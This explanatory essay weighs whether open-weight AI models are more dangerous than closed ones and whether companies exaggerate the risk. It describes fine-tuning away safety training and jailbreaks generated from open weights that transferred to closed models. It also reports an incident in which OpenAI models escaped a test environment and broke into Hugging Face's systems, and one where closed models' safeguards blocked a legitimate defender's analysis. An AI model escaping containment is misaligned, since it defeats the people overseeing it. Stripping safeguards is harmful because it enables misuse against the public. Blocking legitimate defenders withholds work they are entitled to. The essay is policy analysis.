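# Open and Closed Generative AI: Whether Open Weights Are Unsafe, Whether Companies Exaggerate the Risk, and Why Releases Are Uneven

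## What "open" and "closed" mean, and the claim in dispute

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or computer code, using patterns learned from existing material. Companies, and a few universities and institutes, build the large models behind it. Some publish their finished models for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own machines and sell access, as OpenAI does with most of its GPT models and Anthropic does with Claude. Critics of publishing say that developers can't take back a dangerous model once they have released it. Defenders answer that many of the warnings come from firms that sell access to unpublished models, which could be true even if the critics are right.

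Developers mainly publish or withhold a model's weights, which are a very large file of numbers. A modern model is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a repeated process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake, so that it does better. Programmers don't write the weights by hand, and researchers still have a poor grasp of how they produce a given answer. But anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

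*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of how such a file is made. In pre-training, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge, the team trained its largest model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Next, the team fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on new examples to change how it behaves. The team trained separate copies in five areas, including search and scientific reasoning. A program scored each attempt, and the training favoured the successful ones. The team then merged the copies and trained the merged model on worked demonstrations. All the fine-tuning took 13.3 days.

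Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and pre-training takes most of the computing power. Fine-tuning can be far smaller in scale; they cite researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. A person who downloads the weights therefore gets the results of pre-training for free and can redo the fine-tuning, for example to adapt the model to a minority language or to legal drafting, or to train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

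### Downloading a model and paying for one

People can download Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, or pay to use it on Moonshot's machines. The software developer Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters, the technical word for the weights and a few related numbers. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens it returned. Paying users need only an account, while running a downloaded model of this size takes much more hardware than a home computer has. Many people therefore rent open models too. On the day of the release, seven providers offered K3 through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Small models need far less hardware. The smallest K2-Horizon model takes up 2.2 gigabytes, and its makers designed it for phones.

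*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish downloadable weights. More people can access the model. They can change it more deeply and run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone else. The developer cannot take the model back and by default cannot see how people use it. Several co-authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. But OpenAI, which earns its money mostly from closed models, made the same point about recall when it published weights. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

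Central control of a hosted model also means that its users can lose access to it. *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that a US Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in 2026. No one can withdraw an open-weight model this way once thousands of people have copied its weights.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

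Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers can build some into the weights by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or by fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. The rest run outside the model, on the provider's computers. The provider can filter what users type and what the model returns, monitor for suspicious patterns of use, and ban accounts that break the rules.

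A downloaded model includes only the safeguards built into its weights. OpenAI told gpt-oss users that in some contexts they would have to build extra protections to replicate those around its hosted models. A responsible company that offers an open model to customers can do this, and the model's developer can sometimes arrange monitoring with the large hosting services. But a person running the model at home can leave these protections out.

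Safeguards trained into a model's weights remain when the weights are released, but anyone who downloads the weights can alter them by fine-tuning. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should refuse. It can work on both open and closed models, but unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't change the weights, and the provider of a closed model can fix the vulnerability for all users. How well each kind of safeguard works in practice has to be tested by experiment. Some closed providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which complicates the comparison.

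### The range of release

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a gradient, as Solaiman argued in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), based on releases from the previous five years. Her six levels are fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. An API lets other software send requests to the model. Staged release fits awkwardly because it describes a timetable, while the other levels describe what an outsider gets. Solaiman treats hosted fine-tuning only as an extra that some APIs offer. Bengio and colleagues sensibly give it its own level, because it lets customers change the model's behaviour while the provider keeps the weights.

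| Release option | What an outsider gets | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Flamingo | Yes |
| Hosted access | An app or a chat window | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| API | Access from the outsider's own software | Claude 4 | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Further training on the provider's machines | GPT-5 | Yes |
| Open weights | The weights, to run and alter anywhere | DeepSeek-R1 | No |
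| Full open source | Weights, code and training data | K2-Horizon | No |

The last column marks the distinction that matters most for safety. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can still update filters, monitor use, cut off access or shut the system down. A closed model is therefore any model whose weights stay with the developer, however many people pay to use it. Arrangements between open and closed have a poor record. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterward, but they leaked 12 days later.

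An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever else the developer withholds. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it, under a free licence. People commonly call both "open source", as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) noted, and companies have little reason to correct them. James Landay of Stanford prefers to call weights without data "open distribution", since a user can run such a model and still not find out what went into it. K2-Horizon shows how much the fuller standard involves. Besides the final weights of six models, the team released 380 intermediate checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

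Some licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use, modify and sell a model almost freely. Others attach conditions, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds open models, says these are not open-source licences. Kimi K3's licence, for example, applies a condition to companies that sell access to models and whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', passes $20 million over twelve months. They must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Such terms can bind a cloud company but do little to stop a criminal, so the argument about misuse is almost entirely about the weights rather than the licence.

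Developers can copy some of a closed model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. This is one way for open developers to catch up with frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The lag is the time between closed models reaching a score and open-weight models matching it.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months while it studied possible harms. Meta released LLaMA in early 2023 and limited who could have the weights, but they spread beyond the people it had approved. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allowed broad reuse. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *The Capability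 Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, and Moonshot published the weights about ten days later. Between the announcement and the release of the weights, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models and using banned Nvidia chips to build K3, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026); Nvidia's chief disagreed. Amid talk of a ban on Chinese open models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned Washington in an open letter against "premature restrictions". OpenAI also signed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

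### The three claims

Two years before that letter, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argued against the companies' warnings in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*. They wrote that for-profit entities often "claim open source Gen AI is fundamentally unsafe" and use this claim in public to argue against any open release. They also wrote that these entities often exaggerate the risks, and that their warnings discourage other developers from releasing openly. They called this discouragement one of the main factors behind the skew, the uneven pattern of what developers release and what they withhold. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence, because any of them could be false even if the others are true.

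Whether companies call open models fundamentally unsafe can be checked against their public statements. Eiras and colleagues name no company and cite no statement here, so the evidence has to come from other sources, and it has to be strong to support the word "fundamentally". When OpenAI released two open models in 2025, it wrote that open models have "a different risk profile" from closed ones, which is a much milder claim. Opposing the release of one particular model is also a narrower position than opposing open release in general.

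Whether companies exaggerate the risk depends on how large it is. The paper's conclusion says the risks are "often" exaggerated, but an earlier passage rebutting four common arguments for keeping models closed says only "sometimes". The earlier passage suggests that the motive is "possibly" the economic interests of market leaders. One such suspicion is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. But a motive doesn't show that a warning is exaggerated, because a company can profit from a true one. Nvidia, which sells the chips that open and closed models run on, can likewise profit from a sound argument for openness. The test has to be marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. Some of the evidence on marginal risk comes from studies of uplift, which is how much a model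 improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

The claim that warnings cause the skew is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what developers would have done if nobody had warned them. Eiras and colleagues present it as something they believe. Their survey of 40 language models found that training data and safety tests were much more closed than weights, but it does not show why. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and privacy among the reasons for withholding parts of a system, alongside fear of misuse. Eiras and colleagues also accept that models are expensive, and that companies should recover some of their spending and open models only as far as makes economic sense, which would produce a skew even without warnings.

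Eiras and colleagues also limit their case to "near to mid-term" models, defining these stages by technology and adoption rather than dates. The near term is early use of existing methods. The mid-term brings wide adoption and further scaling, with no radical improvement in capability. The long term begins with an advance that makes AI dramatically more capable, perhaps through a new design. Which stage the models of 2026 belong to is debatable. They may still be mid-term, since K2-Horizon uses the transformer, already the standard design in 2024, and the paper expected AI agents in that stage. But the paper's argument also relied on the judgement that catastrophic threats such as chemical warfare were "not a substantial concern for existing models given their limited capabilities". In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests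 could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. A defence of openness based on models' limited capabilities therefore has to be made again for each stronger generation. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the paper, does extend the case to the long term, arguing that openness would help alignment research and preserve a balance of power. However, it describes the debate about AI that advanced as highly speculative.

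## The case that open weights are more dangerous

The case for danger compares two ways of releasing the same model, so it doesn't depend on open models being more capable than closed ones or their developers being more careless. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that publishing a model's weights tends to carry more risk than offering the model through an interface its developer controls, because outsiders can then disable the developer's safeguards and train in new abilities without supervision. The developer's tests before publication are therefore a weaker guide to what the model will do afterwards.

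### The premises

Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they have released them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason in July 2025 when he postponed the company's open model for more safety tests, in a post reproduced in Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025). Websites that host models can still delete them, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but a determined wrongdoer can look for a copy that somebody has saved or uploaded elsewhere.

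The developer of an open model also can't see what people do with their copies. When customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, the provider can inspect the training examples, and it can choose its customers. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, points out that people can download an open model anonymously, so bad actors have access by default.

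Users can remove the safeguards that come with a downloaded model. Seger and colleagues noted that deleting a single line of code was enough to disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter, and Stability AI later removed unsuitable images from the training data instead. Fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes is harder because it takes suitable data, computing power and roughly the knowledge from a graduate course in machine learning. Running a finished model costs far less than training one. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and between 0.2 and 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt.

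Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites research in which this happened and standard tests often missed the change. Publishing one model's weights can also make other models easier to attack. Researchers used the weights of two open models to produce jailbreaks automatically, and these also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

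A developer who finds a flaw after release can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. This is already a problem with ordinary open-source software, whose users skip updates more often than not. Seger and colleagues think the problem will be worse with AI because users have less incentive to update. A software patch usually makes the program better for its user, while a safety patch often stops a model from doing something it could do before. People who want that function, criminals most of all, have a reason to keep the old version.

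Licences do little to stop criminals, and they may not stop governments either. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used the models for Chinese military purposes.

These risks matter most if attackers gain more from a published model than defenders do. With ordinary software, publication usually helps defenders more, because attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, programmers can usually fix them completely, and automatic updates spread the fix. Drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, Seger and colleagues argue that these conditions hold less well for AI, because researchers don't understand models well enough to repair many faults cleanly, and some remedies need changes in society as well as in code. They call this conclusion tentative because the balance will vary with the model and the use.

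In a July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worried that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Vaccine researchers with the same model as the attacker may design a vaccine sooner, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

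### What defenders of openness accept

Signatories of the industry letter of 24 July 2026, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accept several of these premises. The signatories, more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August, acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the weights leave the developer's control on release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Google and OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), by researchers outside the companies, including Yoshua Bengio and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, describes the problem in similar terms.

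The letter disputes the conclusion that closed models are safer. It argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. It adds that outsiders can breach or misuse closed models, and that these models can fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect. The point about breaches is fair, since a thief who stole a closed model's weights could do anything that someone who downloads open weights can. But it supports guarding the weights more than publishing them, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

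Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. They disagree partly because they use different examples. The letter uses cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find a flaw and may be able to send out a repair quickly. Amodei uses biology, where the repair might be a vaccine. Both could be right about their own example, which would make it hard to defend a single answer for all open models.

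It is also unclear how long safeguards will remain easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against tampering. But even Anthropic's statement mentions promising research by the company and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make open releases safer.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much permanence can matter. Suppose a model has a flaw that makes it useful for a certain crime. People make 10 attempts a day with its help, and the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 3%, an uplift of two percentage points. The number of extra crimes is then:

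attempts per day × uplift × days the flaw stays usable

If the model is closed and its provider fixes the flaw after 30 days, there are 10 × 0.02 × 30 = 6 extra crimes. If the model is open and stays useful to criminals for three years, there are 10 × 0.02 × 1,095 = 219.

The open model does 36.5 times as much harm entirely because its flaw stays usable for longer. The ratio is the same at any misuse rate and any uplift above zero, provided the two models have the same rate and uplift. The number of crimes, however, depends on both. With no uplift, neither model adds any crimes, however long the flaw stays usable.

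| Invented assumption | Extra crimes, closed model | Extra crimes, open model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 219 |
| 1 attempt a day instead of 10 | 0.6 | 21.9 |
| Uplift of 0.1 percentage points instead of 2 | 0.3 | 11 |
| A better open model replaces this one after 180 days | 6 | 36 |
| The open model needs costly hardware and draws only 2 attempts a day | 6 | 43.8 |
| The closed provider takes a year to find the flaw | 73 | 219 |

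When a better open model is released, criminals may switch to it and go on committing the same crimes, which then count against the newer release. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up in this way over successive releases. The older model's obsolescence reduces the total risk only if newer models help defenders enough to lower the uplift to criminals.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, suggesting that a minor lab might publish the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028. He thought that by then far stronger closed systems would probably discover a terrorist group using it to build a bioweapon, though he said he wasn't confident. The post's author replies that this would take global surveillance, which few AI leaders openly support and no country could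 easily impose alone. The author also thinks AI help with bioweapons is arriving before the powerful defences are. If so, there is a dangerous period before those defences arrive, and a model published during it can't be withdrawn.

The formula also leaves out severity. Suppose that one group a year tries to start an epidemic, and that a model adds one percentage point to its chance of success. An open model would add roughly a 3% chance of an epidemic over three years, while a closed model shut off after 30 days would add less than 0.1%. So few attempts would hardly matter for most crimes, but even a small chance of an epidemic is serious, which is why people who argue that open weights are more dangerous so often focus on biology.

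However, shutting off a closed model doesn't erase the answers it has already given. Seger and colleagues note that a few uses of a model may be enough for some harms, such as finding one critical weakness in infrastructure. The permanence of open weights matters most for crimes that need the model repeatedly, such as fraud, and for long projects with many problems to solve.

### Banning, withholding and testing

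People draw at least three conclusions from these premises: that governments should ban open weights, that developers should withhold models above some level of dangerous capability, or that every capable model should face safety tests before release. Public debate often treats these as the same position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, for instance, describes the two companies warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models, though its headline suggests stronger opposition.

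The premises give little support to a general ban, because they apply equally to harmless models, which nobody would need to recall. In the July statement, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Open weights are also a fairly small part of the fears he describes there. His main concern is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than American ones and use them for military superiority or repression. He wrote that this danger does not depend on whether those governments publish the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. Open weights matter to his secondary concern, which covers cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. But he says only that open weights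 "potentially" present a higher risk than closed models.

The ban that US officials were reportedly considering at the time would instead have stopped American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei opposed it because the attackers he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His opposition carries some weight because, as he acknowledged, the ban would have shielded American AI companies from competition. However, Lawfare repeats a claim that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The claim comes from an anonymous source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration, and Lawfare's version of it names no company.

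Seger and colleagues expected some future models to be too risky to publish, "at least initially", such as those that could materially help someone develop biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They did not claim that any 2023 model had reached that point. They argued that if a developer found significant threats that the benefits didn't outweigh, it should withhold the weights and offer access in other ways, for example through a research API or supervised downloads for auditors. It could publish the weights later, once society had better defences.

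Özcan and colleagues, who also have no model to sell, put the burden of proof on the developer. They would open an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. This matters because tests are often inconclusive, as Anthropic's were on one model's help with bioweapons, according to the forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. A developer with that result would keep the weights under Özcan and colleagues' rule but might still publish them under Seger and colleagues' rule, depending on how it judged the threat and the benefits. The post also separates whether releasing such a model would be bad from whether people should campaign against its release, and someone could answer yes to the first and no to the second. The February forum post, for example, expresses fear of open models but doesn't support regulating them today.

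OpenAI has applied a version of the threshold view to its own model. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how, before releasing gpt-oss, its researchers trained copies to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity. The copies did worse than o3, a closed model that was below the company's "High" danger level, and this contributed to the decision to publish. In Washington, OpenAI supports openness within a national framework for evaluating models, but according to Axios it has not spelled out how that would work. Companies that publish their weights can hold a similar view. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines promises to test rigorously, release in stages, and choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step.

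Anthropic says it supports mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei wrote that tests should establish whether open models are riskier, rather than anyone deciding this in advance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, but Bengio and colleagues write in it that developers of open-weight models should evaluate the risks before releasing them, including what people could do after removing the safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that every step before release matters more because nobody can reverse a release.

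Amodei demands testing but doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, and without some consequence a testing rule wouldn't prevent harm. The same rule could also affect open and closed models very differently, even if they have the same dangerous knowledge. A closed model might pass because its provider filters and monitors its use, but an open model would have to pass with its safeguards removed, since current methods can rarely prevent users from removing them. Mandatory testing could therefore leave closed release as the only option for the strongest models. That may be the right result if the danger is real, but it would also benefit companies that sell closed models.

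Voluntary testing is also a weak safeguard because one careful developer can do little about a danger that a competitor is about to release. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. In August 2026 the Trump administration told leading AI companies that its new voluntary safety-testing framework would not cover open-weight models. Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion article, defended the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different security properties and that treating them alike would create paperwork without giving equal protection.

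## The case that the danger is exaggerated

Nobody can recall published weights, but critics of open models may still overrate the safety of closed ones. Eiras and colleagues argued this in 2024 by rebutting four claims: that closed models have inherently stronger safeguards, that developers can always restrict access to them, that governments can make closed developers safer through regulation, and that the developer must deal with every safety problem. They named no company that had made any of these claims. For the general call to keep generative AI closed, they cited only Seger and colleagues, who had no model to sell and wanted to withhold only some future models. The four claims are also easier to refute than the claim that closed models are usually safer, because they use words such as "always".

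### Four rebuttals and their best replies

Eiras and colleagues conclude from the evidence on safeguards that closed models aren't clearly safer than open ones. They accept that closed models did better in several studies, but researchers still got past their safeguards by disguising requests, writing them in other languages, and fine-tuning the models through the providers' own services. They add that it may be impossible to prevent all misbehavior by a model, and they expect open models' safeguards to improve.

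A safeguard can fail sometimes and still prevent a lot of harm. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, compares open and closed models to a pistol left on the table and one locked in a cabinet. Breaking into the cabinet also carries some risk. Newton, a technology columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, points out in *A big week for AI denialism* that a closed provider can suspend an offender's account or report the misuse to the police, and that neither option exists with open models. He is correct about anyone running a model on their own machine. Still, the failures of closed models' safeguards do show that a model isn't safe just because it is closed.

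On access, Eiras and colleagues answer that developers can lose control of closed models too. An early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of the company's models. Some developers also install closed models on customers' own machines, particularly for governments, and may not be able to get them back. These cases show that developers don't always keep control of closed models, but they are exceptions, while publishing the weights makes the loss of control certain. Eiras and colleagues also list the inability to withdraw or update open models as a safety risk.

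A better objection is that the power to cut off access to models can hurt honest users. The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 was one reason the British government began to assess what losing the top American models would cost its economy, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). It also had to consider whether companies without those models would be more exposed to cyberattacks.

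Eiras and colleagues argue that rules for large companies do little to stop criminals, who can build their own models and sell them illegally. Some closed developers have also released models with poor safeguards. Strict rules might therefore mostly raise costs for honest users. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the best reason to regulate closed developers anyway. Clark writes that most AI policy assumes a few companies running proprietary models, where someone can apply filters or identity checks. A powerful model that anyone can copy removes that point of control.

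Criminals are also unlikely to build a frontier model themselves, given the cost. A homemade model might be good enough for scam emails, but for anything harder they will probably need a model that someone else trained. That model could be foreign. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) observed that US regulators can't directly control a Chinese company's release of its weights. Regulating only American developers would leave criminals free to use foreign models, so this rebuttal is stronger against national rules than against international ones.

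The rebuttal about responsibility is the most useful of the four because it addresses what a model adds to a crime. Someone planning a chemical attack still needs chemicals and equipment, might find the same information on the web, and might ignore the model's advice. Internet providers, cloud companies, social networks and the police also protect people. Eiras and colleagues conclude that safety can't be the model provider's job alone.

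Defences outside the model, such as controls on chemicals and monitoring by cloud companies, do help. But they work against users of both open and closed models, so they don't make the two equally safe, and removing the provider's safeguards leaves more for these defences to catch. How much they help also varies a great deal between crimes. A hacker needs no controlled chemicals, and if he runs the model at home, no cloud company sees him preparing the attack.

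### How openness could protect people

The rebuttals only reduce the advantage of keeping models closed. The July 2026 industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft and others signed, goes further and argues that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, which many outsiders inspect and repair. They want safety rules to address "real and demonstrated harms" instead of assuming that closed systems are safer.

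Outsiders have already done useful safety work with open releases. Eiras and colleagues mention researchers who checked public training data for toxic material and studied what happens inside models, as well as safety tools such as Meta's LlamaGuard. Interfaces to closed models usually hide information that this research needs.

But the comparison with software is only partly right, because weights are much harder to interpret than source code. People who have only the weights also can't inspect the training data or repeat the developer's safety tests. The argument from scrutiny therefore supports full open source better than it supports the open-weight releases the letter defends.

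An attack on Hugging Face that same month illustrates the signatories' argument about defenders. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This required sending them large volumes of real attack commands, which their safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. AI let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes the company's advice that other defenders have a capable model ready to run before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and the attacker's data on the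 defender's own systems.

This incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders and that an open model can get around the problem. It is weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers, since GLM-5.2 would answer an attacker's requests just as readily. Closed providers could also give vetted investigators a less restricted model, although the investigators would still have to send sensitive data to another company. The attack came from a closed developer's models, so keeping the weights private did not prevent it. Artzi draws a different lesson, that Hugging Face at least knew whom to hold responsible.

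The letter also warns about single points of failure. If most hospitals and banks relied on two or three hosted models, a breach or hidden flaw in one could affect thousands of organisations at once. More models would reduce this risk, but a very popular open model could also become a single point of failure, and it would be harder to repair.

### Zuckerberg's argument from the balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Axios for *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he is "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He says the same of hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break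 into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems.

Zuckerberg also expects the police and the military to get more out of the same models than criminals do, because they will have more computing power. He thinks the most dangerous outcome would be for leading developers to keep their powerful models to themselves, because nobody else would have a system strong enough to check them.

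The lawyer example works because the two sides' advantages cancel out. An epidemic is different, because having a superintelligent biologist on your phone doesn't make you immune. Zuckerberg is more cautious about this risk and calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused major harm with them, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change strategy if harmful examples began to appear. A company can change strategy quickly if it hosts the model, but once it has released the weights, it can change only its next release, which may be too late.

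Much of the essay is also about access rather than weights. Zuckerberg promises billions of people free or cheap personal AI agents, with an auction for extra computing power, and Meta could provide all of this while keeping its weights private. Several competing closed developers could check one another too. Unlike these arrangements, open weights let users keep a model that its developer or a government wants to withdraw. But whoever owns the computers still has an advantage. Kahn reports that Amodei replied to critics that month that open models only partly reduce the concentration of power, since people still need computing power to train and run them.

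In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly objects that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could instead require independent audits or make companies pay for the harm their products cause. This seems right, though governments can also misuse such powers, and Zuckerberg fears concentrated power in governments too.

### The accusation of self-interest

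Many defenders of openness also argue that companies have a motive to exaggerate. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said in 2023 that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they didn't want to compete with open source. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), Ng called this fear a weapon for lobbyists. In a post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture.

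In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks again warned of controls driven by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". That month Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, repeated his own accusation and cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof that open models make defence easier.

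The mechanism they describe is plausible. A safety test costs roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so it takes a much bigger share of the small company's money. Kahn's newsletter reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year. A hypothetical $10 million test would take about 0.015% of that, but half the annual revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle complicated certification.

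Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down leading companies and help smaller ones, for instance by exempting companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level. Such exemptions would solve the start-up's problem in the example, but they would do less for the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear, a company whose open model has nearly caught up with Anthropic's.

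There is also some direct evidence of commercial motives. Fortune (2023) reported that one of OpenAI's leaders said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for staying closed. The same person expected it to become obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

Even so, a company's motive can't show that its warning is false. Suppose a reader puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%. If the company would give the same warning whether or not the model was dangerous, the warning isn't evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 20% rather than drop to 5%. Discovering the motive is a reason to ignore the company's word and look for other evidence.

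Some of that other evidence comes from people without the motive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. LeCun wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to ban open models, but he didn't accuse them of greed. Sacks similarly said on a podcast in March 2026 that Anthropic's motives might have been ideological, according to the partisan site MRC Free Speech America (2026). If so, Anthropic may believe its warnings, and Sacks's real disagreement is with the policy.

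The warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count in which risk, regulation and restrictions made up five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic that year, about eight times OpenAI's rate. Critics said this emphasis helped provoke the restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. This doesn't prove that the company was sincere, since a self-serving strategy can also backfire.

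"Regulatory capture" is also a conclusion that needs proof. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A testing rule that prevented epidemics wouldn't be capture, even if Anthropic had written every word. Critics therefore have to show that the danger is small, or that the rule is a bad response to it, before they can call the rule capture, so the charge can't be used as proof that the danger is small.

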